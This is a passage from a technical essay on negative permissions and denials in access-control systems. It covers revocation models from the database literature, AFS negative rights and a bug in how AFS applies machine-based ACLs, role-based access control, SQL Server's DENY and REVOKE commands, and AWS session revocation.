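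Another remedy is to separate the right to deny from the right to grant. Bertino and colleagues suggest this in their footnote but do not develop it. Two years later, in *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism*, they called it a simple extension but still left it out, arguing that people use grants and denials as exceptions to each other and so should be able to issue both. Cramer and Casini separate the two rights in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. In their framework, overriding everyone else's grants to a person requires a separate permission, which the owner can give to some people and not others. If B had this permission and D did not, D could not lock B out. If both had it, the outcome would again depend on who acted first.

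Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues consider an organization in which everyone except the head has exactly one direct superior. Only that superior can grant a person a privilege, but anyone above the person can deny it. They argue that permission should come from the direct superior, but that a threat may need a quick response when that superior is away. Under this rule, subordinates cannot deny privileges to the people above them. The rule would not suit the eight-grant example, where D received the privilege from two people, neither of whom is above the other.

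### When the person who issued the denial leaves

A denial needs support just as a grant does, so a cascade can delete it. In the earlier case, B denied D at time 80. If A now revokes B's privilege with cascade, the system deletes both A's grant to B and B's denial. C's grant to D is then no longer blocked, so D can again read the table and grant access to others. Bertino and colleagues mention two ways for the block to end, either through this cascade or by B lifting the denial.

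The result follows from System R's definition of revocation, because if A had never granted B the privilege, B could not have denied it to D. Still, it is strange that a command meant to reduce access can increase it. According to Cramer and Casini, an earlier framework by Hagström and colleagues was meant to prevent this by letting nothing override a denial. But it let people delete denials, which can have the same effect.

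Cramer and Casini think the increase is right in one situation, when the revocation takes away someone's authority to override other people's grants. If B was a thief who locked D out, the owner should not have to search for the damage after removing B. Their argument is less convincing if B acted honestly. Suppose B denied D access for misusing customer data and then left the company, and A revoked B's privilege with cascade as a matter of routine. D could read the data again, and A might not know that B had ever denied D access.

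A could avoid this by listing B's denials before the revocation and reissuing those that should stay. A could also deny B the privilege instead of revoking it. Because B's denial would predate A's, it would keep its support and D would remain blocked.

The noncascading revoke also preserves the denial. In its full definition, the procedure copies the sign of each record it reassigns, so the revoker takes over denials as well as grants. If A revokes B's privilege without cascade, the catalog will show that A denied D at time 80, and C's grant to D stays blocked. The paper does not discuss this consequence, which seems desirable when an honest administrator changes jobs.

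A then has to manage a denial without necessarily knowing why B issued it, and the record has no field for a reason. If D asks for access again, A can lift the denial with one command, but may first have to find B and ask whether that is safe.

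## Negative rights in the Andrew File System

In the database model, a denial can disappear when the person who issued it loses authority. This cannot happen in the Andrew File System (AFS), because an entry on an AFS access list holds only a name and a set of permissions, with no record of who added it. Carnegie Mellon University and IBM began the Andrew project in 1983 and planned for more than 5,000 workstations sharing one file tree. Its developers called denials "negative rights", and administrators could use them to cut off one person's access quickly in a system this large.

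### Removing a group member took a day

Every AFS directory has its own access list, which can name users and groups. Satyanarayanan (1990) reports in *Scalable, Secure, and Highly Available Distributed File Access* that in the first two versions, a user had the combined rights of every group they belonged to, directly or through another group. Administrators changed the membership data offline, and the changes typically took effect once a day.

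Suppose a laboratory dismisses an assistant at ten in the morning. An administrator removes the assistant from the laboratory's group, but the file servers may treat the assistant as a member until the next day. Until then, the assistant can read, and perhaps delete, whatever the group can. Removing the whole group from the directory's access list would be faster, but it would lock out everyone else in the laboratory. The administrator could then restore their access by listing them one by one, which is tedious for a group of eighty.

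A denial avoids the delay because it goes on the directory's own access list. The file server checks that list before allowing a request, so it can refuse the assistant even while the membership data still lists the assistant in the group. Satyanarayanan argued that negative rights "decouple" rapid revocation from the spread of membership data. Removing a member from a group takes effect only as fast as the servers receive the update, but administrators can use denials for urgent cases and let membership updates stay slow. Satyanarayanan considered this particularly valuable in a large distributed system.

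However, a denial covers less than a membership change. It applies to one directory, and denying lookup there also blocks access to the subdirectories, but the group may have access to directories in many other places. Removing the assistant from the group covers all of them, but takes effect a day later. It therefore makes sense to deny the assistant access to the most sensitive directories immediately, change the membership, and delete the denials once the change has taken effect.

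As with revocation, the assistant may keep copies made earlier, because workstations store the files their users open and the designers assumed that people might tamper with their own workstations.

The third version of AFS, begun in 1988, let users change group memberships directly through a dedicated server, and the changes took effect immediately. Negative rights stayed in the system, but administrators no longer needed them to work around slow membership updates.

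### Adding up rights, then subtracting

People still use AFS through OpenAFS, an open-source version. Its seven standard permissions are lookup (l), read (r), insert (i), delete (d), write (w), lock (k) and administer (a). Lookup lets a user list a directory's files, and a user needs it to use any of the other permissions. Administer lets a user change the access list.

According to OpenAFS's *The AFS ACL Permissions*, the server first collects the permissions that the normal section of the list gives to the user and the user's groups. It then subtracts every permission that the negative section denies to any of them:

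rights = (all matching normal rights) − (all matching negative rights).

The order of the entries makes no difference, and a single denial outweighs any number of grants. Debian's *fs_setacl*, the manual page for the command that edits access lists, has an example with these entries:

| Section | Name | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | system:authuser (everyone who has logged in) | r, l |
| Normal | pat:friends | r, l, i, d |
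| Normal | smith | r, l, i, d, w, k |
| Normal | pat | all seven |
| Negative | terry | r, l |

Suppose terry is one of pat's friends. The normal entries give terry r, l, i and d, and the denial takes away r and l. Terry still has i and d but cannot use them without l, the lookup right. Everyone else in the group is unaffected.

Anyone with the administer permission can delete a denial, no matter who added it, whereas only the issuer can lift one in the 1997 database model. If an administrator denies a colleague read access but leaves them the lookup and administer permissions, the colleague can remove the denial. The owner of a volume (a set of files that administrators manage as a unit) can always repair its access lists, much as a table's owner is immune to denials in the database model.

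The command is easy to misuse. The word "none" normally removes a user's permissions, but in the negative section it removes the denial, so the user can again get access through the normal entries. To deny terry all permissions, the administrator has to enter "all".

### Logging out to escape a denial

A denial is useless if the same list grants the denied permission to system:anyuser, the group that includes people who have not logged in. When a user logs in, the workstation gets a token that proves the user's identity to the file servers. The command "unlog" discards it. If terry has been denied read permission and runs this command, the server treats terry as an anonymous member of system:anyuser, so the denial no longer applies and terry can read the files.

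The manual page's example is close to this situation. Its next command clears the list and writes a new one that gives system:anyuser read and lookup permissions. The command also deletes terry's denial, but keeping the denial would have made no difference.

In a system with only grants, a user cannot gain access by giving up an identity, because that only removes the grants attached to it. If the system also has denials, giving up an identity removes the denials against it too, so the user may end up with more access. A denial is therefore reliable only if its target cannot give up the identity it names, or would lose the underlying access by doing so.

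The original list meets the second condition because it grants access to system:authuser instead of system:anyuser. If terry logs out, the denial no longer applies, but terry also loses the right to read. Terry could still get around the denial with a second account, which would belong to system:authuser but not be named in the denial. An AI agent that can start subagents under new identities presents a similar problem.

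This failure comes from granting system:anyuser the right to read, not from the subtraction rule. That grant lets people without an account read the files, and no denial against a named user can make them private again. The administrator has to remove the grant first.

### Jane and the local machines

The other failure is harder to notice because the access list looks correct. AFS 3.2 let administrators grant permissions to machines as well as people, by putting a machine's network address in a group and the group on an access list. A library could use this to let anyone at its computers read a directory.

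The server works out the user's rights and the machine's rights separately and gives the user both. Altman (2023), in *Altering the processing of IPv4 (aka Host) ACLs to enforce negative rights*, explained why this breaks denials. The server subtracts the user's denials only from the user's rights, and the machine's denials only from the machine's rights. It then combines the results, so a right denied to one can still be granted through the other.

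Altman, who has worked on AFS software, illustrated the problem with a user called jane and a group of machines called local-hosts. In both of his access lists, everyone has lookup, and everyone who has logged in has lookup, read and lock. The lists differ in their entries for jane and the machines:

| Entry for jane | Entry for local-hosts | Expected rights for jane at a local machine | Actual rights |
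|---|---|---|---|
| read denied | read granted | l, k | l, r, k |
| l, r, k, w, i and d granted | w, i, d and a denied | l, r, k | l, r, k, w, i, d |

With the first list, the denial works as long as jane connects from elsewhere, so she can look up and lock files but cannot read them. If she moves to one of the local machines, the server adds that machine's right to read to hers after applying her denial, so she can read everything. Someone trying to keep jane out of the files would probably not think to check which machines are on the list.

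The second list is meant to make the local machines safer. An administrator might want to limit them to read-only access because attackers could easily take them over. But jane's own entry gives her permission to write, and a denial against the machine cannot remove that permission. An attacker who takes over a local machine while she is logged in could therefore change or delete her files.

In symbols, let Nᵤ and Dᵤ be the normal and negative rights that match the user, and Nₘ and Dₘ those that match the machine. An administrator who has read the user guide would expect

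(Nᵤ ∪ Nₘ) − (Dᵤ ∪ Dₘ),

but the server computes

(Nᵤ − Dᵤ) ∪ (Nₘ − Dₘ).

The two agree when nobody uses denials, which may help explain why the defect lasted more than thirty years. Altman thinks an earlier design may have avoided the defect. The software once had a call to fetch the combined group memberships of a user and a machine, and a server using that call could have collected all the grants before subtracting all the denials. He suspects that the developers switched to separate lookups to reduce load on the server that stores memberships, but he did not have the source code to confirm this.

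### A proposed fix

On March 7, 2023, another developer, Andrew Deason, had proposed adding a warning to the manual that mixing machine entries and denials would "generally not work as expected". Altman argued two weeks later that OpenAFS should treat the behavior as a bug, and submitted two code changes that would make denials prevail.

Changing how a file server reads old access lists is risky, since some people could suddenly lose access. Altman argued that sites without denials would notice no difference, and that sites with them had probably used them because they had no easier way to limit access. Those sites are now giving out more access than they intended. He was willing to offer a setting that temporarily kept the old behavior, but he did not want sites to have to turn on the stricter rule, because those that failed to do so would remain exposed without knowing it.

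Altman later reported that a site wanted to give every machine on part of its network read-only access, which the file server cannot enforce under the existing rule. A proposed setting on the machines could make them read-only, but the server could not enforce it. Botsch (2023), a programmer at Cornell, replied that he generally favored fixing the bug.

It is unclear whether OpenAFS adopted the fix. OpenAFS (2026) does not list it among the changes in version 1.8.16.1, from June 2026, but the list covers only a handful of recent changes. Debian's copy of the manual page, dated January 2025, also lacks Deason's warning. An administrator who relies on that page could still write either of the lists in jane's example and expect it to work.

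Jane's case shows why every route to access must check for denials before granting it. The original rule worked while all rights came from users and their groups. Machine addresses then added a second route, and its code checked only its own denials. Developers who add another route must find every kind of denial that should apply to it. With a default refusal, the equivalent mistake is to miss a grant, which is less dangerous because it keeps out someone who should have access.

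### Denials read as grants

Software can also turn a denial into a grant. Positive Technologies' *PT-2021-30824* (2021) describes AFS client programs that saved an access list's negative entries in its normal section. If such a program saved the list with terry's denial, it would grant terry the permissions that pat wanted to withhold. The file server cannot detect the error, because a list that gives terry permission to read is valid.

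OpenAFS 1.8.14 gave the command that saves access control lists a new number because an implementation from outside the project had mishandled denials, according to Debian's *Accepted openafs 1.8.14~pre1-1 (source) into unstable*. The new number lets the server recognize programs that build the lists correctly.

Programs that only read access lists can make the same mistake. In the undated MIT bug report *Negative ACLs are ignored*, andersk noted that two scripts appeared to treat negative entries as positive. If another service uses such scripts to decide whom to admit, it may let in a user whom the file server correctly refuses.

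### Removing the entry instead

OpenAFS recommends denying access by leaving the person off the access control list, or by removing the permission from their existing entry. The manual page calls negative permissions "generally unnecessary and not recommended". This advice is sensible because every program that reads the list has to interpret a denial correctly, and removing the entry avoids that requirement. Removal also works whether or not the person logs out.

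Some users turn to negative permissions when they do not need them. In a 2011 mailing-list discussion, an administrator wanted a group to be able to put files throughout a shared directory, except in one subdirectory reserved for the group's own administrators. He thought he needed negative permissions to remove access inherited from the directory above, but each subdirectory has its own access list, so he could leave the larger group off that one. In *Supergroups and ACL inheritance*, Allbery (2011) replied that negative permissions are "mostly an attractive nuisance", because few administrators need to grant access to everyone in a group except specific people, which is what they are for.

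A person whose entry is removed from an access list can still get access through a group. OpenAFS warns administrators to check for this, since someone who belongs to six groups on the same list may keep a permission after losing their personal entry. The usual fix is to remove the person from the group that grants the permission, but that group may belong to someone else who needs the person to stay in it for other directories. Nobody can remove terry from system:authuser and still let terry log in. If every logged-in user except terry should be able to read pat's reports, terry is in the same position as Tim in the earlier example, and a denial is the simplest solution.

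## Later models: denials that can be overridden and denials that spread

In the 1997 model, a denial always overrides a grant. This suits Tim, the one employee who should not read a table, but it means that an owner who has denied a whole group cannot let one member back in. Other designers chose different rules, partly because no standard specified which to use. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems, which required systems in the more secure classes to support explicit denials for named users and groups. As Lunt (1991) points out in *Discretionary Security for Object-Oriented Database Systems*, the criteria do not settle what happens when a person has a grant and one of their groups has a denial, or the reverse, so each vendor had to decide.

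### Three rules for the same conflict

In Tim's case, the employees' group has a grant and Tim has a denial. If denials always take precedence, Tim has no access. He also has no access in SeaView, where a user's own records override those of the user's groups. In ORION, an object-oriented database built at the research consortium MCC, the more specific group's record takes precedence. ORION allows records only for groups, so Tim would need a group of his own inside the employees' group, and a denial for it would override the grant to the larger group.

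The rules give different results when a group is denied access and one of its members is granted it. In Lunt's example, a database has an object for the spaceship Enterprise. The object's access lists deny access to the captains' group but grant it to Kirk, who is a captain.

| Rule | Employees granted, Tim denied | Captains denied, Kirk granted |
|---|---|---|
| Denial always wins (1997 model) | Tim stays out | Kirk stays out |
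| Personal records beat group records (SeaView) | Tim stays out | Kirk gets in |
| The more specific group wins (ORION) | Tim stays out, if he has his own group | Kirk gets in, if he has his own group |

SeaView looks at group records only if the user has no personal ones. Bertino and colleagues noticed that this has an awkward side effect. If the employees can read a table and the owner then individually grants Tim, one of them, the right to insert rows, Tim can no longer read the table until the owner also grants him read access that way.

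ORION gives too much access to people who belong to several groups. A person gets access if any of their groups has a grant that nothing overrides, even if their other groups have denials. If Tim is both a researcher and a consultant, a grant to the researchers lets him in although the owner has denied the consultants. ORION also passes a denial up to the larger groups that contain the denied group, but not down to its subgroups, so denying the consultants does not deny a team within them. It also requires a grant or a denial for every possible access, so owners must write a denial for everything they don't want to allow.

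The effect of a group denial also depends on whether people can choose which group to act for. Lunt describes systems in which a person works with the privileges of one group at a time. Tim could then avoid the consultants' denial by working as a researcher, much as terry escaped a denial in AFS by logging out. Only a denial against Tim personally would still apply.

### Strong and weak records

The 1999 model in *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism for Relational Data Management Systems* lets whoever makes a record decide whether it allows exceptions. Every grant and every denial is either strong or weak, a distinction that ORION introduced. Four rules apply when records contradict each other:

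1. A strong record overrides a weak one.
2. Two strong records may not contradict each other, and the system rejects any command that would make them do so.
3. Between weak records, the more specific one wins, but only along the paths of group membership that pass through it.
4. If contradictory weak records still apply to someone, the system refuses access.

To illustrate the third rule, suppose a company's software developers include researchers and consultants, and Tim is both. The owner of a table weakly grants access to the developers and weakly denies it to the consultants. A consultant who is not also a researcher belongs to the developers' group only through the consultants' group, so the denial overrides the grant. Tim also belongs to the developers' group as a researcher, and nothing on that path of membership overrides the grant.

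A weak record for subject s overrides a contradictory weak record for group g on every membership path from the user to g that contains s. The record for g still applies to the user if at least one path has no such override. For Tim, both the grant and the denial apply, and the system refuses access. The owner may have meant to exclude every consultant, or only those who have no other claim to be developers, and the records are consistent with either. The owner can resolve the conflict by adding a record for Tim himself.

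Allowing denials to be overridden fixes several problems with the rule that denials always win. An owner can weakly deny the consultants access and then exempt Matt with a personal grant. Exceptions can also have exceptions, so the owner could instead exempt one team of consultants but still deny one member of it.

Denials by subordinates also do less damage, because an owner can delegate the right to make weak records only. If A delegated to B, C and D on these terms, D could still deny B access, but A could restore it with one strong grant. In the 1997 model, A needed a series of revocations that also temporarily cut off C.

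In the 1997 model, a denial on a table also blocked every view built from it. In the 1999 model, if the denial on the table and the grant on the view are both weak and name the same person, that person can read the view but not the table. The table's owner can therefore deny someone the full data and still let them see a summary.

Owners can still apply an older rule, such as letting denials always override grants. To do this, they make every denial strong and every grant weak. Lunt, who proposed a similar scheme for object-oriented databases, makes records for individuals strong and those for groups weak, so that individual records take precedence as they do in SeaView. In the 1999 model, one owner can use different rules for different tables. For example, a table of public information might have a strong grant to everyone, while another table might have a weak grant to everyone and a strong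 denial for non-citizens.

### The price of exceptions

Where the 1997 implementation marked blocked grants in advance, the 1999 model searches the user's groups when a request arrives. It looks for strong records first, which can mean checking every group the user belongs to. If it finds none, it searches for weak records, moving up from the user and stopping on each path at the first record it meets. For a user with no personal record and no effective denial from any group, the second search examines

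1 + Σᵢ min(wᵢ, hᵢ)

users and groups. The sum runs over the paths from the user to the top of the group structure, where hᵢ is the length of path i and wᵢ is the distance to the first group on it with a weak record. Ten paths of four groups each would mean at most 41 checks, which is little work for a computer.

The burden on people is harder to measure. The system may reject a new strong record because it contradicts an older one elsewhere in the group structure, and it may reject a change to the groups for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, a company wants to include a group of consultants temporarily in its staff group, but the system has to refuse because this would bring contradictory strong records together. A denial that a table's owner made years earlier can thus stop a manager from reorganizing a team.

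Weak records never stop a command, but deleting one may expose contradictory records for larger groups that it had been overriding, and somebody who could previously read a table may then be refused. The paper concedes that owners need tools to find such conflicts, since resolving them requires knowing other people's records and who belongs to which group. It gives algorithms that report the conflicts a new or deleted record would cause.

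Adding a more specific record doesn't always resolve a conflict either. If the same group has both a weak grant and a weak denial, the owner must delete one of them or add a strong record, but the owner can't add a strong record that would contradict strong records for the group's members.

### Holding against later grants

Hagström and colleagues (2001) classified ways to revoke a privilege partly by whether they delete a grant or add a denial. They call the denial *resilient* because, unlike a deletion, it stays in force even if other people grant the privilege later.

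However, a denial's resilience depends on the conflict rule. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, observe that if grants take precedence over denials, resilience disappears and a denial is useful only for temporary suspension. A rule that the newest record wins has the same effect. In the 1999 model, a later grant to Matt overrides a weak denial against the consultants, so an administrator who wants a denial that nothing can override has to make it strong.

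### One denial, local and global

Denials can also differ in how far they spread. In the scheme of Hagström and colleagues, a local denial takes access only from its target, while a global one also takes it from everyone whose access depends on the target. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014), Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues restate both kinds step by step for a system in which grants take precedence. In that system, a denial directly blocks only grants that its issuer made to the target.

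Take the chain from A to B to D to E to G in the eight-grant example, leaving out C and F for now. B denies D globally:

1. The system adds the denial, which blocks B's grant to D.
2. D no longer has an unblocked chain from A, so D's grant to E is blocked too.
3. E has lost its chain as well, so E's grant to G is blocked.

If B's denial is local, the system also copies any grants by D that the denial has blocked, with B as the grantor. E then has a chain of grants from A through B, and E's grant to G works again.

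| Grant | After a global denial | After a local denial |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | usable | usable |
| B to D | blocked | blocked |
| D to E | blocked | blocked, with B to E added |
| E to G | blocked | usable |

Neither denial deletes anything. The system can undo the global one by removing the denial, but to undo the local one it must also remove B's new grant to E. Cramer and colleagues therefore suggest labeling such grants with the denial that produced them. The 1997 denial also does not affect E and G, but it does this without making any copies.

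With C and F back in the example, B's denial achieves nothing in either form. C's grant to D is unaffected, so D, E, F and G all still have a chain from A. Under the 1997 rule, the same denial would have blocked D. Cramer and Casini conclude that a denial confined to the issuer's own grants cannot be resilient, because a resilient denial must hold against other people's grants. For a temporary suspension, they think it is better to delete only the one grant and leave the grants further down the chain on record.

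When a denial affects other people's grants, Cramer and Casini let the issuer choose whether it is resilient. A nonresilient denial blocks existing grants but not new ones. The system attaches a "shield" to each later grant to record that the earlier denial does not affect it. A nonresilient denial is useful when an administrator wants to remove someone's present access but trusts colleagues to decide whether to restore it.

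### When two administrators act

The denial schemes of Hagström and colleagues have flaws that show up only when several people issue commands. Cramer and Casini describe one that depends on timing. Suppose A has granted a privilege to B, B to D, and D to E. B is about to revoke D's privilege with cascade. Meanwhile A, unaware of this, is about to issue a local denial against D that covers everyone's grants to D.

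If A acts first, the system gives E a new grant from A, and E keeps access after B's revocation. If B acts first, the cascade deletes D's grant to E, so there is nothing for A's denial to copy. E's access therefore depends on which command arrives first. Cramer and Casini object that a deleted grant is supposed to leave no trace, yet in the first case E still has access because of it. Their own framework preserves the effect of the target's grants through special nodes called bridges, which they designed so that the order of the two commands would not matter.

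The other flaw is a security hole involving denials under a rule that gives precedence to people earlier in a chain. Under this rule, B's decision about E overrides the decision of D, who depends on B. In the eight-grant example, B and C both granted the privilege to D, and D granted it to E. If B and C each then deny E, every chain from A to E passes through somebody who has denied E, so E should have no access.

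But E gets access, because the scheme blocks D's grant to E only if D depends on the person who issued the denial. D has grants from both B and C, so D does not depend on either one alone. The system checks each denial separately, so neither blocks the grant. Cramer and colleagues reported this problem in 2016, both in the original definitions and in a later formal version by Aucher and colleagues.

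Their remedy is to examine whole chains. A person has access only if there is a sequence v₀, …, vₙ such that:

- v₀ is the owner and vₙ is the person;
- each member granted the privilege to the next;
- no member has denied it to anyone later in the sequence.

The chain through B fails because B denied E, and the chain through C fails because C did.

This closes the hole but can make access very slow to check. Cramer and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a chain exists is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast when there are many users. Finding a path through a graph is normally easy, but here including one person early in the chain can rule out someone much later, because the first has denied the second.

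The proof uses this to encode logic puzzles. The early part of the path sets each variable to true or false, and the later part must pass through one statement from each of the puzzle's conditions. Denials stop the path from using a statement that contradicts the values already set. A user at the end of the graph has access exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The weakness in the flawed definitions is also what lets them run in only quadratic time. Cramer and colleagues show that fixing a maximum chain length m makes the problem polynomial, with a bound of nᵐ for n users. With 1,000 users and a limit of five, that bound is still 10¹⁵. The strict hierarchy described earlier, in which only a person's direct superior can grant them a privilege, works much better because it leaves just one possible chain to check for each person.

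If a denial always won, B's denial alone would keep E out, and the system would not have to trace how D got the privilege. But B would have to be trusted with the power to override everyone else's grants to E, which the precedence rule was meant to avoid.

### Roles and the case against denials

Some researchers prefer to avoid denials. In role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as nurse or payroll clerk, and people get permissions by taking on roles. Sandhu and colleagues, who developed influential models of this kind in the 1990s, found denials confusing and preferred constraints, which limit what administrators can set up. For example, a constraint might prevent anyone from holding both the roles for submitting and approving payments. The system checks the constraint when someone assigns a role and rejects any assignment that breaks it, so it never has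 to resolve a conflict between a grant and a denial.

Roles also weaken the original argument for denials, which was that any of a table's many administrators could undo another's decision. Al-Kahtani and Sandhu, in *Rule-Based RBAC with Negative Authorization*, note that usually only a small number of security officers can assign roles. These officers can agree among themselves to keep someone out.

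Denials can become confusing in role hierarchies, where a senior role normally includes the permissions of the roles below it. Suppose a hospital rule denies certain people the role of nurse. If the denial applies only to that role, anyone it covers who can become head nurse still gets a nurse's permissions. If the denial spreads upward, those people can't become head nurse, even if they meet the stricter requirements for that job. Al-Kahtani and Sandhu allow both versions but suspect that organizations often don't want the denial to spread.

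They nevertheless added denials to roles in 2004, because large organizations had begun to assign roles automatically. A bank with millions of customers cannot have an officer consider each one, so it writes rules that assign roles based on people's attributes. The rule writers cannot foresee every combination of attributes, and denials guard against the ones they miss. In one example, an army commander can delegate the commander's role to a staff officer, but a denial prevents anyone below the rank of lieutenant colonel from receiving the role, even if the commander wants them to have it.

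Al-Kahtani and Sandhu propose that a denial should override automatic rules but not an explicit authorization from a security officer, which can be limited to a set period. In one of their examples, a hospital's rules deny first-year residents the role of emergency-room doctor, but the hospital wants their help during the holidays, when many doctors are away and more patients arrive. If denials always won, someone would have to delete the rule and remember to put it back in January. With a temporary authorization, the residents can work in the emergency room until it expires, and the denial then takes effect again automatically.

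With automatic denials, the more rules a person satisfies, the more likely they are to lose a role under one of them, which Al-Kahtani and Sandhu find counterintuitive. To address this, a further variant lets a denial override a grant only when the two rules are related, meaning that anyone who satisfies one must also satisfy the other. If the rules are unrelated, the grant overrides the denial.

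None of these variants works if people supply their own attributes, because someone who knows the rules could leave out the attribute that triggers a denial. The system has to look up the attributes itself.

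## Denials in SQL Server, Amazon Web Services and agent identity systems

Administrators of SQL Server, Microsoft's relational database, manage access with three commands. GRANT gives a user or role a permission, and DENY forbids them to use it. REVOKE removes a grant or a denial, according to Microsoft's *REVOKE (Transact-SQL)*. If Tim has been denied permission to read a table but belongs to a role that can read it, revoking the denial lets him read the table.

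Microsoft's *Get started with Database Engine permissions* describes using DENY instead of REVOKE to take back a grant as a common mistake. Suppose Tim can read a table both through a personal grant and as a member of the employees' role. An administrator who only wants to remove the personal grant should revoke it, which leaves Tim with the same access as his colleagues. DENY would stop him from reading the table, because a denial overrides the role's grant too.

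### A later grant can remove the denial

In the 1997 model, a denial stays in force whatever people grant later, but in SQL Server a later grant can remove it. A denial against Tim survives a grant to a role he belongs to, but granting Tim himself the same permission on the same table removes it. Microsoft mentions no exception for denials that somebody else issued, so if B denies D access and A later grants it without knowing about the denial, A may undo B's decision. Bertino and colleagues introduced denials to solve this problem.

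SQL Server groups tables into schemas, and B can guard against this by denying D the permission on the whole schema, which overrides any grant on a table inside it. But D then also loses access to the schema's other tables. Revoking a schema-wide grant would not have the same effect, because D would keep any grants on individual tables.

SQL Server is stricter than the 1997 model about who can issue a denial. According to Microsoft's *DENY (Transact-SQL)*, the issuer needs the CONTROL permission on the object, or a higher permission that implies it, so the grant option is not enough. D, who has only the grant option, therefore cannot lock out B. Bertino and colleagues suggested a similar remedy in their footnote.

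In SQL Server, nobody can deny a permission to an object's owner or to members of the sysadmin role, who administer the whole server. Microsoft's *Determine effective Database Engine permissions* explains that SQL Server does not check permissions any further for sysadmin members. A denial therefore cannot stop a thief who has taken over a sysadmin account, so someone has to disable the account or remove it from the role.

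The recorded issuer of a denial may not be the person who ran the command. If Raul owns a table, Mary can add "AS Raul" to her DENY command, and the catalog will show Raul as the issuer. She can use the same clause to revoke a grant that Raul made, even if he is unavailable. As with reassigned grants, though, an investigator would need a separate log to learn who ran the command.

### What CASCADE does to a denial

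Bertino and colleagues chose not to block the grants D has made when someone denies D the permission. In SQL Server, however, if D received the permission with the grant option, DENY fails unless the command includes CASCADE, which also denies the permission to everyone D granted it to. Microsoft's *DENY Server Permissions (Transact-SQL)* gives an example in which an administrator uses CASCADE to stop a user called Annika, and everyone she had granted the right to, from connecting to the server.

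In the eight-grant example, D has the grant option, so an administrator who denies D must use CASCADE, which also denies E and F. This can remove more access than a cascading revocation, because the new denials also override any grants that E and F have from other people. It is unclear whether G is denied too, because G got the permission from E, and Microsoft's description covers only the people who got it from D. An administrator who wants to remove G's access would need to check whether the denial applies to G.

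REVOKE also requires CASCADE if the person received the grant option, whereas PostgreSQL requires it only if other grants depend on the one being revoked. SQL Server's documentation describes no form of DENY or REVOKE that removes access from D, who has the grant option, while reassigning D's grants. An administrator can do something similar manually by first granting E and F the permission and then revoking D's with CASCADE. The cascade removes the grants D made, so the administrator's own grants should survive.

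Microsoft warns that cascading revocation of a permission given with the grant option removes both grants and denials of that permission. Listing the denials before a cascade is therefore worthwhile, as in the 1997 model.

Microsoft does not promise that removing a denial with REVOKE will restore a grant D held on the same table before the denial. A new GRANT is a safer way to restore D's access because it both removes the denial and gives the permission.

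### A column that stays readable

SQL Server has one documented exception to the rule that denials win. A denial on a table does not override a grant on one of its columns. SQLAuthority's *SQL Server Fix Msg 230 Level 14 State 1* (2014) demonstrates this with a table called SecureTbl, whose columns include an ID, a name and a social security number. An administrator denies a user called Pinal the whole table and then grants one column:

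- DENY SELECT ON SecureTbl TO Pinal
- GRANT SELECT (ID) ON SecureTbl TO Pinal

If Pinal asks for every column, SQL Server returns errors for the name and the social security number, but a query for the ID alone works.

The 1999 model also allowed exceptions to denials, but whoever issued the denial chose whether to permit them. Microsoft calls the exception in SQL Server an inconsistency that it has kept so that older software still works, and plans to remove it in a future release. According to Microsoft's *DENY Object Permissions (Transact-SQL)*, the behavior also differs on servers that run in a special mode for Common Criteria, an international security standard.

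In SQL Server, a denial on a table does not override a grant on one of its columns, so an administrator who wants to keep someone out of the whole table has to look for column grants too. A missed grant may expose only harmless IDs, but it could also expose salaries or diagnoses. When Microsoft removes this exception, the people who use those columns will lose access, so software that relies on it will need changes.

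### Why AWS cannot delete a session

SQL Server can delete a grant because the record is in its own catalog. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), access also depends on credentials that users hold. When a person or program "assumes" a role, which is a set of permissions that many people can share, AWS issues temporary credentials for the session. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, these stay valid until they expire, and AWS cannot revoke them. A laptop, a running program or a thief may have copies, so deleting one record would not remove them all.

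AWS gives the example of John Doe, who is leaving his company. He assumes a role at 8 a.m. for a 12-hour session, the longest the role settings allow. At 9 a.m. an administrator revokes his credentials in the company's sign-in system. John can no longer sign in, but he can keep using the role until 8 p.m.

AWS cannot cancel John's credentials, but it can make them useless because it checks their permissions on every request. Deleting the role would stop him, but it would also stop everyone else who uses it. Removing permissions from the role would affect them too, and it might not stop John, because a resource such as a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants him access. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* notes that such a policy still gives access unless the role's policy explicitly denies the action. An AWS administrator therefore sometimes needs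 a denial even when nobody is likely to grant the access again.

### Denying sessions by their age

The "Revoke active sessions" button adds a denial that depends on when a session started. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how it works in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the part of AWS that controls permissions:

1. An administrator who can attach policies to the role presses the button and confirms.
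2. IAM attaches a policy called AWSRevokeOlderSessions, which denies every action on every resource to sessions that started before a cutoff.
3. IAM sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that start or renew before the policy has reached every part of AWS.
4. On each request, AWS compares the cutoff with the time at which it issued the credentials.

In symbols, the denial applies when

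t(issued) < t(cutoff).

Suppose an administrator presses the button at exactly 9:00, so the cutoff is about 9:00:30. Mary Major, one of John's colleagues, uses the same role.

| Session | Credentials issued | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| John's | 8:00:00 | AWS refuses every request |
| Mary's first | 9:00:20 | AWS refuses every request |
| Mary's second | 9:05:00 | works normally |

The denial depends only on the role and the time, so it blocks Mary's first session along with John's, even though she did nothing wrong. She has to start a new session and may lose unsaved work. If she uses AWS's command-line tool, she may also have to delete its stored credentials, because the tool keeps them until they expire.

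The AWS cutoff makes everyone sign in again, but it does not end anyone's authority as the blocking time in the 1997 model does. It therefore keeps John out only if he can no longer sign in. If the company had forgotten to disable his account, he could start a new session at 9:05, just like Mary.

The policy can stay in place without affecting anyone who signs in later. All the role's older sessions expire within 12 hours of the cutoff, and after that the policy blocks nothing. If it were deleted at noon, John's credentials would work again until they expired at 8 p.m.

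An administrator can also write the policy by hand with a different cutoff. Only temporary credentials record when they were issued, so this kind of denial doesn't affect permanent access keys. If John also had a permanent key, someone would have to disable it separately.

### How long the denial takes to spread

AWS warns that policy updates may take a few minutes, and it guarantees no time by which the denial will take effect everywhere. For its commercial Regions (the geographic areas where it runs data centers), IAM has a single control system in Virginia. AWS says this system sends changes to a read-only copy in each Region, which is used to allow or deny requests there. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* adds that stored copies of older data can cause further delay.

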